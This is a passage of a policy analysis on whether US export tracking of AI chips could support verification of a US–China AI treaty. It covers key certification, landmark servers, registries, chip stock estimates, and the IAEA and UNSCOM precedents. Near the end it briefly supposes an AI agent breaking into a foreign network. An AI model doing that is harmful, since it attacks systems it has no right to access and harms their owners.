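A treaty could let inspectors follow up such tips without making the source public. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can call for a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could abuse this power to get into a site that interested it for other reasons, so the rules would need to limit what inspectors could see. The rules would also need to let inspectors treat a refusal as evidence, as Nvidia did when Megaspeed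 kept it from opening the boxes.

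## How much of that could export tracking supply?

Avellar and Grunewald argue directly for reusing export checks. They say that future AI agreements would need credible monitoring, and that export controls offer "an opportunity to test the mechanisms" such agreements could rely on. The effort would be worthwhile even without a treaty, because it would immediately improve export enforcement.

Avellar and Grunewald make this argument in their abstract and executive summary but don't develop it. The body adds one related point, that diverted chips are hard to track or recover, so smuggling today would complicate verification later. They don't say which agreement they have in mind, which of their ten checks would suit it, or what would have to change. They chose the ten partly because each could start within about a year using existing legal powers, technology or institutions. That standard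 is sensible for export enforcement, but a treaty would need new legal powers in every member state.

The argument is sound as a claim about testing. Negotiators would learn far more from a timing system that had run on a million chips for a year than they have from the H100 prototype. But some parts of that system would be much easier to use in a treaty than others, and the system would not cover most of the world's AI chips.

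### Two different questions

An export check is used to determine whether a chip has left the country where it is licensed to be, but treaty inspectors must establish whether they can account for all the chips.

Export enforcement is useful even when it finds only some of the smuggled chips. If BIS finds 3,000 of 10,000, it has 3,000 leads and has made smuggling more expensive. But when inspectors count chips for a treaty, any they miss could be used to cheat. The world has AI chips equal to very roughly 40 million H100s. A system that located 99 percent of that capacity would leave the equivalent of 400,000 H100s unaccounted for, enough to reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations in about a week.

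The two checks also require different information. BIS mainly wants to know that a chip is outside China, and a quick reply from the chip to a server in Singapore can show that. Treaty inspectors would need to know which building the chip is in so they could check what it computes. They would need this for chips in China too, whereas an export system treats a chip that has reached China as lost.

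Harack and colleagues call the state that has to demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. They note that some agreements require states to be both at once. Under export controls, however, the United States is only ever the Verifier.

A treaty would also change who is likely to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald rated their checks against state-linked buyers, companies that hide behind intermediaries, and brokers set up to resell chips. These groups operate mostly in countries such as Malaysia, whose government has offered to help. Under a treaty, the cheat could be the government of the country where the chips are. That government could order data center staff to lie, copy keys in its own laboratories, and keep inspectors out.

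### Keys and landmark servers

The secret key in each chip is the part of export tracking that carries over most directly to verifying an agreement, because a Chinese inspector can check a signature made with the key as easily as an American inspector can. Recent Nvidia chips in American data centers already have such keys.

A treaty would need a different way to certify those keys. Nvidia issues the certificates for its own chips, which is acceptable when BIS is checking a neocloud in Johor. Under a treaty, China would be relying on an American company to identify American chips. If Washington ordered Nvidia to put the same key in two chips, one could answer location checks from its declared site in Virginia while the other ran at a secret site. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei. Inspectors from both sides could watch the keys being installed at the factory, or the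 two states could attach a processor that both had examined to each chip.

Protection against a government with a good laboratory is still missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies key extraction as the main security problem for location checks and describes a possible remedy, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). This is a secure processor that works alongside the AI chip, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. An export system designed to catch smugglers might never need such elaborate protection, so BIS's trial would probably not test it.

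The landmark servers would need new locations. Export checks can use servers outside China, close to where the chips are supposed to be, but those servers are poorly placed for locating chips inside China. Huawei has a large AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, about 1,400 km from Seoul. Even if a chip there answered a server in Seoul at the full speed of light in fiber, the circle of possible locations would include Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo. Servers in Taiwan or Japan would narrow the area somewhat, but inspectors would need landmarks inside China to tie the chip to a building.

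China would presumably want landmarks in the United States too, and each side would want to run its own. Anyone can check a signature later, but not a reply time, because only the server records when the answer arrived and its operator could write down any time it liked. Chinese inspectors would have no reason to accept times recorded by Nvidia, and American inspectors would not accept Huawei's.

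Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since running even 100 extra servers would cost less than $1 million a year at IAPS's prices. But each side would have to let the other keep servers on its territory, connected to its networks and protected from its own security services. The landmark servers could time messages to one another, so an operator might notice if someone had moved or interfered with one.

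### The registry and the reports

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a registry that would ideally include re-exports from third countries, though they doubt every government and reseller would cooperate. A treaty registry could use much the same entries: an identifier, an owner, a site and the date of the last successful check. It could also reuse the procedures for recording a repair or a change of owner.

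Export tracking could not supply the starting point for a treaty registry, which has to begin at the factory. A chip would enter the BIS registry only when somebody exported it, so a chip that stayed in the United States would never appear. Taiwan would be a good place to count, because companies package almost all advanced AI chips there, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch AI used this fact to trace chips to different countries through customs records. Chips made and packaged in China would need a separate count.

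A treaty registry also needs reliable records of which chips have been scrapped. BIS has little reason to care whether an old H100 in Johor has been destroyed or stored, provided it doesn't turn up in China. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, so owners will soon be retiring millions of them a year. If a country reported scrapping a million H100s but secretly kept 5 percent running, those 50,000 chips could reach the 10²⁶ cap in 58 days. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the chips being destroyed, or at least collect the remains.

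The reporting rules in the Chip Security Act would be most useful for making BIS work out how long a chip can be out of contact before its owner has to explain, which explanations are acceptable, and how often they turn out to be true. Negotiators can only guess at the answers today. A few years of BIS records on broken servers, late installations and false alarms would give them better evidence, although chips in Malaysian neoclouds may not behave like those in a Google or Alibaba data center.

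The reports would go only to BIS. Under a treaty, the United States would have to pass similar reports to China or to an international body, including reports about its own missing chips. No published version of the bill provides for that, or requires reports from American companies whose chips never leave the country.

### Auditors and inspections

Inspection methods would need the least adaptation, partly because many of them came from arms control. Inspectors could check an Alibaba or Microsoft data center much as they would check one in Singapore.

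Avellar and Grunewald also suggest borrowing the laser curtain that nuclear inspectors use, which combines video cameras with laser scanners to create an invisible perimeter around guarded items. Someone who fed the cameras false pictures would also have to fool the lasers. This would suit a treaty well, because the *Mechanisms* report recommends finding the chips once and then keeping them under watch. A laser curtain around a row of racks could show that nobody had carried a chip out between visits.

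Random return requests, which make owners bring chosen chips to a US embassy at short notice, would be much harder to adapt to an international agreement. If the rule were reciprocal, Microsoft would have to pull working GPUs out of a data center in Virginia and take them to the Chinese embassy. Washington would probably not agree to that, because embassy staff could study the chips before returning them. Both sides might accept a neutral laboratory, but it would have to be close enough for owners to deliver the chips at short notice.

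If BIS began accrediting private auditors, a treaty organization could hire people with the same training and use the same checklists. But an auditor who depends on BIS for accreditation could not be neutral between the United States and China, so the treaty would need its own inspectorate or joint teams.

An international agreement would also need another way to get auditors into some data centers. A neocloud lets an auditor in because it wants to buy more Nvidia chips next year. Google designs many of its own chips and keeps most of its data centers in the United States, where export rules give BIS little power over it. American law would have to require access to those sites, and Chinese law would have to require access to Huawei's.

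Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of cloud companies that would come close to checking what the chips did. Each company would report its large customers' use twice a year, and auditors would compare the customers' totals with the company's billing records and its logs of which chips each customer had. A customer could split its work among several providers to stay under a limit, so cloud companies would share information about such patterns, as banks do to detect fraud.

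The same bookkeeping would help inspectors look for a training run split among several clouds. It would show how many chip-days each customer bought, but not whether they trained a model or ran an existing one. A company that trained models on its own chips would have no bills to compare. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their checks require some trust in the exporter or the chip's owner. A treaty would therefore still need the verification hardware and the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose.

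### How many AI chips are there, and where?

Nobody has a complete count of the world's AI chips, but Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough one. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In April 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimated that Google had about 5 million at the end of 2025, roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

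Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million arrived that year, perhaps 11 million of them in the last nine months. By October 2026, new capacity was doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the first nine months of 2026 would have added about 22 million, for a total of some 42 million by the end of September. This extrapolation includes chips that have since broken down, because Epoch AI bases its totals on sales.

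Epoch AI also used customs records to estimate where the chips went. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That would put about 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States, 4 million in China and 8 million everywhere else. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* gave a similar estimate for the United States in October 2026, "upwards of thirty million."

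The Chinese figure is less certain. ChinaTalk estimates that China has Chinese-designed chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents gives about 1.7 million, not counting lawful imports. China probably has between 2 million and 4 million. Almost 1 million more are in Southeast Asian data centers that Chinese companies can use remotely.

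The table applies these estimates to the groups of chips a treaty would have to cover. It assumes an export mandate like the Chip Security Act, which would take effect some time after Congress passed it.

| Group of chips | Rough size, in H100-equivalents | Would the mandate track them? | What a treaty would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported after the mandate, outside China | None yet | Yes | Checks on what the chips compute |
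| Exported earlier, outside China | About 8 million | Only if someone re-exports or resells them | A count at each site; location software where the chips have keys |
| Inside the United States | About 30 million | No | A full inventory, inspections and foreign access |
| Lawfully sold to China | Unknown; the US approved 879,000 recent chips but few have shipped | Only those shipped after the mandate | China's consent, and landmarks in China |
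| Smuggled into China | 290,000 to 1.6 million by the end of 2025 | No | A declaration by China, or a search |
| Chinese-designed | About 1 million | No | Keys, a registry and factory counts |

The mandate would therefore initially cover no existing chips except those that changed hands. Nvidia's own requirement for foreign neoclouds should cover some of the 8 million chips exported earlier. Even if every chip outside the United States and China eventually had a location check, those chips would provide only about 18 percent of the world's computing power. That share is also falling, since 78 percent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States.

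The *Mechanisms* report points out that export controls can make a treaty easier to verify by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. Few companies would have to take part, too, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Records from these five companies would be a good start on a world inventory, but BIS wouldn't get them by tracking exports.

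Google would be a particularly large gap. At the end of 2025, almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents came from TPUs, the chips it designs itself. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to another 2 million H100s. Google would need a location check for any TPUs it sent to data centers abroad, and could leave it switched off in the rest.

### Approved sales to China

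The US government has approved the sale of far more AI chips to China than companies have delivered. BIS approved the export of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

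Few of those chips seem to have arrived. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that "very few" H200s had shipped, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. The records the committee released in November mark several of the largest orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

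The gap between approvals and deliveries affects how many chips export tracking could cover. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so delivering all the approved chips would add roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as China's stock of Chinese-designed chips. These chips would need a check before export only if Nvidia resumed shipments after a location mandate took effect.

A tracked H200 at an Alibaba data center would help verify a treaty, because it would be one of the few chips in China with a known key and a record in an American registry. But the Chinese government could order Alibaba to block the location messages. BIS could respond by refusing further sales, but that would have little effect if the government didn't want the chips.

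### Smuggled and Chinese-designed chips

Better export tracking would reduce future chip smuggling and produce a list of the chips that still went missing. If 50,000 chips stopped responding in Malaysia, a treaty organization's inspectors could use that list to ask China to account for them by serial number. The inspectors would have only estimates for chips that disappeared before the mandate.

Trade statistics may help to narrow those estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). At $30,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for a little over 100,000 chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because the two countries may have classified some ordinary shipments differently. Still, inspectors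 could make this comparison without access to the chips, and a state would have to falsify its customs records to defeat it.

Export enforcement could also discourage the owners of smuggled chips from coming forward, as treaty inspectors would want them to. US prosecutors want to find out who bought the chips and punish the people who supplied them, and few owners would declare their chips if the declarations became evidence in an American court. Negotiators might have to offer an amnesty for past smuggling, which Congress would probably dislike.

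An American export mandate can't cover Chinese-designed chips. To track those chips, Huawei and other Chinese companies would have to put keys in them, and China would have to let inspectors count production at its factories. The inspectors would still miss chips that foreign factories made for these companies. One part of the November 2026 BIS rule closes loopholes that let Chinese companies have AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*.

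Counting chips in China would also be slow. According to 何's report of Epoch AI's figures, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on slower models. Inspectors there would have to check nearly twice as many chips as the world average for the same computing power.

### How long would a forbidden run take?

The following illustrative calculation estimates how quickly a state could break a cap of 10²⁶ operations using a small share of the chips that export tracking would miss. A run at the cap takes about 2.894 million chip-days on H100s at 40 percent utilization, so dividing this figure by the number of chips gives the time in days.

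The estimate of China's untracked stock includes 1 million H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips and 660,000 of smuggled chips. It leaves out lawful imports, so it may be too low. The estimate for the United States is the 30 million H100-equivalents in American data centers. The last column halves utilization to 20 percent because a secret run might have to combine different kinds of chips at scattered sites.

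| Country | Share of untracked stock used | H100-equivalents | Days at 40% utilization | Days at 20% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1% | 16,600 | 174 | 349 |
| China | 10% | 166,000 | 17 | 35 |
| United States | 0.1% | 30,000 | 96 | 193 |
| United States | 1% | 300,000 | 10 | 19 |

Either country could break the cap within a year using 1 percent or less of its untracked chips. The United States could carry out the run in a well-known data center, because export tracking would give China no information about the chips inside.

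If location checks had existed from the start and had prevented all smuggling to China, the Chinese stock in this example would be 1 million instead of 1.66 million. At 20 percent utilization, a run on a tenth of that stock would take 58 days instead of 35, which would help inspectors a little by giving them about three more weeks to notice it. The American rows would not change.

The results depend on the cap. With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, every time in the table would be ten times longer, and China would need almost a year to reach the limit using a tenth of its untracked chips at 20 percent utilization. H100-equivalents are also a crude measure because, as ChinaTalk notes, they ignore memory and software, which affect how useful a chip is. And a state that diverted a tenth of its chips would leave evidence besides location data, such as unexplained power use and customers who couldn't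 get the computing time they wanted.

Faster chips would make hiding easier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations a second with 2 million chips. Each chip would be ten times as fast as an H100, and 10,000 of them could reach the 10²⁶ cap in 29 days at 40 percent utilization. Smugglers' largest single shipments have contained at least that many chips.

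China may make more of those chips in the future. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, told ChinaTalk that China imported about 90 advanced lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025. He thinks that if imports continue at that rate, China could approach or match American AI chipmaking within a decade. Brown wants to restrict the machines, so he has reason to stress the danger, but any growth in Chinese production would reduce the share of the world's chips that American export rules can cover.

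## Would China and other states accept it?

Even a system that tracked every AI chip in the world couldn't verify an agreement unless rival governments believed its results. The United States is setting up location checks to keep chips out of China. But under an agreement, China would have to rely on such checks in American data centers and allow them in its own.

Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, which they call the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A state may believe that revealing enough to prove its compliance would make it less secure. For example, treaty inspectors could use a list of every AI data center in China, with the number of chips in each, to decide where to inspect, but American military planners could also use it to choose targets.

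### Who would control the system?

Under export tracking, American companies and officials make nearly all the decisions. An agreement would have to share them out.

| | US export tracking | What an agreement would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies the keys? | The American chipmaker | A process both states can watch |
| Who runs the landmark servers? | Nvidia or another American operator | Each side, or several states together |
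| Who sees the results? | The chipmaker, the exporter and sometimes BIS | Both sides, within agreed limits |
| Who can inspect in return? | Nobody | Every member |

Whoever certifies a chip's key can also withdraw the certificate. A chipmaker needs this power, for example after someone steals a key. But if the US government made Nvidia withdraw the certificates of 100,000 chips at Alibaba, all of them would fail their next location check, and China would appear to have hidden them. An agreement would therefore have to prevent any company or state from withdrawing certificates alone.

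The results of location checks are sensitive even for a state that obeys the rules, since daily replies reveal how fast a site is growing. Members would have to agree on who receives this information, how long recipients can keep it, and whether they can pass it to their intelligence agencies. Malaysia would care about these rules too, because its data centers serve both American and Chinese customers.

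The United States may find reciprocal inspections as hard to accept as China does. Congress's 1998 law carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives its members no such right. The law also barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for testing. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That would presumably include allowing Chinese inspectors into a Microsoft data center.

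### Does unilateral tracking help or hurt?

Avellar and Grunewald think export tracking helps because it would test the tools that an agreement could later use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives some support for this view. It proposes counting chips and then watching them with cameras, which works only if nobody is smuggling chips. It also says that early work on verification could be crucial even if governments end up regulating only their own companies.

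Export tracking might also get chip operators used to being checked. A neocloud in Johor that had answered location checks for five years would probably object less to an international inspector than one that had never answered any. This is an inference that appears in neither work.

The opposing view is that tracking makes verification look like a weapon and drives China toward chips the system doesn't cover. The support for this view comes from people who were arguing about other things. China's internet regulator cited American tracking plans when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt has warned that export rules encourage foreign customers to do without American technology. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" as they build their own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans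 in charge of military AI*.

The last step of this argument is also an inference, because none of the three has said that China would reject location checks in a treaty because the United States had used them against smugglers. Bessent didn't mention tracking. The Chinese regulator objected to tracking by a foreign company under foreign law, and China could still accept checks it had negotiated itself.

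China had strong reasons, above all the export bans, to make its own chips before anyone proposed tracking American ones, so tracking probably adds little to that effort. The damage to trust may be more serious. The *Mechanisms* report notes that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and cybersecurity preserved its lead. If Chinese officials think Washington built the tracking system to preserve that lead, they'll have good reason to doubt a later promise that it serves both sides. Washington could reduce the damage fairly easily by publishing how the checks work and running them on some of its own data centers too.

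### How the IAEA took over American inspections

The United States once handed the checks on its nuclear exports to an international body. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology, and a 1954 law let the United States export reactors and fuel under agreements with individual countries. Turkey signed the first in 1955. Recipients promised not to use the supplies for weapons, and they allowed American officials to review reactor designs, examine records and visit the sites. As with AI chips today, the supplier set the conditions and its own officials checked that they were met.

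The IAEA opened in 1957. Its founding statute allowed it to take over the checks in such an agreement if both countries asked. But it had no inspection rules until 1961, and those covered only reactors with less than 100 megawatts of thermal power. It extended them to larger reactors in 1964.

Japan was the first country to make the change. The handover worked as follows:

1. Japan, the United States and the IAEA signed a three-way agreement in September 1963.
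2. The two governments gave the IAEA a list of the equipment and nuclear material that the United States had supplied, and promised to report later shipments.
3. IAEA inspectors checked the items on the list under the agency's own rules.
4. The United States suspended its right to inspect them for as long as the IAEA did so. If the IAEA stopped, the American right would revive.
5. If the inspectors found a violation, the IAEA's board could report it to the UN Security Council.

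Many other recipients signed similar agreements over the following years. They had already accepted American inspectors in return for reactors and fuel, so they were only choosing who would inspect them. International inspectors offended national pride less than officials from the supplier did, and a government could object to a particular inspector the IAEA proposed. The United States also pressed for the change as the older agreements came up for renewal.

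The United States made the change easier by accepting some inspections itself. In 1962 it opened four small reactors to the IAEA, and in 1964 it added a commercial power plant at Rowe, Massachusetts. These visits could not reveal much about the American weapons program, but they gave the IAEA practice and showed other countries what an inspection involved. The Soviet Union, which had opposed the IAEA's inspections, began to support them in 1963.

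Some countries still objected. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear program, complained that countries needing outside help were inspected while countries with nuclear weapons were not. Euratom, the nuclear community of six European countries, insisted on inspecting itself, and the United States agreed in 1958. West Germany and Japan later worried that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage against American ones. In 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian nuclear sites to inspection, except those important to national security, but the formal agreement did not take effect until 1980.

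The handover also covered only what the United States had supplied. Israel let the IAEA inspect its American-supplied reactor at Soreq, but not its French-supplied reactor at Dimona, which outside experts believe produced the plutonium for its nuclear weapons. If BIS handed its location checks to an international body, that body would similarly start by checking a country's Nvidia chips but not its Huawei ones.

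This precedent fits Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand well. Their companies want American chips and now need licenses for them, so the United States could offer to accept checks by an international body instead of Nvidia's. The precedent is a poor fit for China, because recipients in the 1960s tolerated inspections in order to get reactors. The United States refuses to sell China its best chips, and China is ordering few of the H200s it can buy.

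The first handover also came eight years after the first American agreement, even though the IAEA had existed for six of those years, and no such agency exists for AI chips.

### How UNSCOM lost its standing

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows what can happen when a national intelligence service uses an international inspectorate. The UN Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few employees of its own and relied on experts lent by governments, which usually kept paying them. The United States provided many of these experts, as well as a U-2 spy plane that photographed Iraq for the inspectors.

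Iraqi security services often moved documents and equipment shortly before inspectors arrived. To find out how, UNSCOM began to intercept the services' radio messages in the mid-1990s. It relied on the United States and other governments for much of the interception equipment and for help interpreting the recordings, so those governments could learn a great deal about the people who protected Saddam Hussein.

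In January 1999, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used this work to gather intelligence for itself. In March the *Post* described a separate operation that UNSCOM's leaders apparently didn't know about. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi weapons sites sent pictures to Baghdad by radio. According to the *Post*, American intelligence had hidden equipment in that system to intercept Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for any government. US officials said that the American help was meant to support disarmament, not to undermine the Iraqi government.

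UNSCOM had already withdrawn its inspectors in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, so the reports did not end the inspections. But they did give Iraq, which had long accused the inspectors of spying, a strong argument against letting UNSCOM back. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining.

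UNMOVIC's inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but would not trade information in return. Iraq still kept the new inspectors out until November 2002, so the UN carried out no weapons inspections there for almost four years.

Landmark servers closely resemble the cameras. An American landmark in Inner Mongolia would also be foreign electronic equipment, connected to a network inside China and legitimately sending messages back to the United States. Chinese officials would probably want to open it, copy its software and watch its traffic. American officials would want to do the same with a Chinese server in Virginia. UNMOVIC's rules on staff and information would help, but they wouldn't show what was inside the server.

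China is also in a much stronger position than Iraq was. The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after a military defeat and kept sanctions in place to make it cooperate. China could refuse to join, or leave after a scandal like UNSCOM's.

### Designs that would need less trust

Several technical designs could reduce each state's need for trust, but none removes it completely. The designs are at different stages of development.

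**Open firmware** would let each state read the code that answers location checks. The chipmaker would publish it, and engineers in Beijing and Washington would each compile it and calculate a short fingerprint of the result. The chip would sign a fingerprint of the code it was running. If the fingerprints matched, both sides would know that the chip had reported running the published code.

Parts of this already exist. Nvidia has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence agent, but not most of its GPU firmware. Since 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have worked on Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware as the chip starts up. But a published design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. A doctored chip could run different code and still sign the expected fingerprint.

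**Jointly built devices** are meant to solve that problem. In nuclear arms control, for example, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on a device to check sealed containers of plutonium from weapons. Detailed measurements could reveal how the weapons were designed, so the device processed them internally and showed inspectors only whether the plutonium had passed. Engineers built prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

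Both sides in such a project want to be the last to examine the device alone, since either could tamper with it. One solution is to build more than they need. Suppose engineers make 20 identical devices. The inspectors choose 10 at random to take home and dismantle, and the host installs the other 10. If the host has doctored two of the 20, the chance that both escape the inspectors' sample is

(10 ÷ 20) × (9 ÷ 19) ≈ 24%

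The inspectors have about a 76 percent chance of getting at least one doctored device. They would also have to recognize the change, which may be very hard in a modern chip.

The FlexHEG secure processor is the best-developed idea of this kind for AI chips. The *Mechanisms* report lists FlexHEGs and jointly trusted data centers among the projects that governments would need to start early. It calls computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order". Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, but governments have not yet begun a serious effort to build such equipment.

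**Landmarks run by several states** would guard against an operator lying about a reply time. Suppose the United States, China and a neutral country each ran a landmark server near a data center, and a chip passed if at least two of them recorded a fast enough reply. One dishonest operator could not make a missing chip pass or a present chip fail, as long as the other two were honest and their equipment worked. But if the neutral country sided with one of the rivals, those two could decide the result. Each government would still trust its own server's reading most, so the vote would mainly matter for official findings.

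Embassies might be able to host some of the servers, because international law bars the host government from entering an embassy without permission. A server in the US embassy in Beijing would be about 400 km from the Huawei data center at Horinger. At the speed of light in fiber, a reply would take at least 4 milliseconds, and a reply that fast would place the chip within 400 km of the embassy. A server in Seoul could at best place it within 1,400 km, an area 12 times as large. But servers in an embassy could easily be suspected of spying, and a 400 km radius is still too large to identify a building.

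The technology for shared landmarks is fairly mature. RIPE Atlas, which Alpay and Alpay used to locate a B200, already has probes at many organizations' sites, and *BFT-PoLoc* describes a way to tolerate some false readings. But the political work has barely begun, since neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to host the other's servers.

**Answers limited to "inside" or "outside"** would reveal whether a chip was in an agreed area without giving its position. The *Mechanisms* report lists as an advantage of remote checks over inspections that they could reveal only a general location. The cryptography for this is mature. Some digital currencies already use it to prove that an amount falls within a permitted range without revealing the amount. A similar proof could show that a reply time was below a limit.

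The limits need to be fixed in advance, though. If a state could choose a new boundary for each question, it could cut the possible area in half every time. China covers about 9.6 million square km, so after 20 answers the remaining area would be

9,600,000 ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 9 square km

An agreement would have to set the boundaries and limit the number of questions. The messages would also have to go through a shared relay that hid the chip's network address, or the server could learn more than the answer was meant to reveal. Inspectors checking a chip's work would still have to know which building it was in.

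| Design | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open firmware | Published code for some components | Proof that the hardware matches the design |
| Jointly built devices | Nuclear prototypes; designs for AI chips | A tested device that both states trust |
| Landmarks run by several states | Public networks of probes; research methods | Permission to place servers in both countries |
| "Inside" or "outside" answers | Working cryptography for similar proofs | An honest timing source; fixed boundaries |

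Better devices would do little to ease a state's fear that visitors will see things they did not come to inspect. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A government could let visitors into a commercial data center in an industrial park much more easily than into one on a military base.

### What other governments might want

The United States and China could not run a full system without other countries. Malaysia has shown some interest in tracking, and its trade minister wants Nvidia to disclose who buys its chips there. But he wants that information for his own government, and Malaysia may be less keen on a system that sends everything to Washington.

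The Netherlands would matter because ASML, which makes lithography machines, is based there. In November 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, supported multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to elbalad.news' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*. They also agreed to keep talking about export controls. Berendsen said export controls were for his own country to decide, and he opposed a US bill to tighten limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

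The statement was about military AI, not chip tracking, but it suggests that the Dutch government would cooperate more readily with an international body than with an extension of American law. John Gong, an economist at a university in Beijing, said that European countries don't want to be left out of talks on AI governance and are increasingly wary of unilateral American decisions.

Inspectors would need to count chips at packaging plants in Taiwan, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would object to its signing a treaty as a state. The IAEA recognized Beijing's government as China's representative in 1971, but it has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. An AI agreement could copy that arrangement, though Beijing might resist it more strongly because the chip industry is so valuable.

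### The US–China talks since September 2026

The United States and China have a formal dialogue on AI, but verification is not on its published agenda. The two governments set it up during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to a statement by China's Commerce Ministry carried in 华尔街见闻's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). Bessent leads the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. They held a first exchange that week on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

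The same consultations cover tariffs, coal, farm goods and direct flights. The two sides also extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. Export controls on chips could easily become part of that bargaining, which might make it harder to discuss location checks as a neutral safety measure.

The U.S. and Chinese governments announced their AI dialogue in almost identical terms, apart from its name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and neither passage on AI mentions limits on AI development, inspections or chips.

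Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics for the next round, according to 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would

- work out what counts as a serious AI risk;
- decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country fails to report one; and
- bring more countries into discussions of AI governance.

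The question of what to do about unreported incidents comes closest to verification. A government would need another source of information to know that its rival had failed to report an incident. Location checks would rarely provide that information, because an AI agent can break into a foreign network while the chips it runs on stay where they should be.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

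Before Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The topics on the agenda need much less verification than such a treaty would.

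The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China said in its account only that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems.

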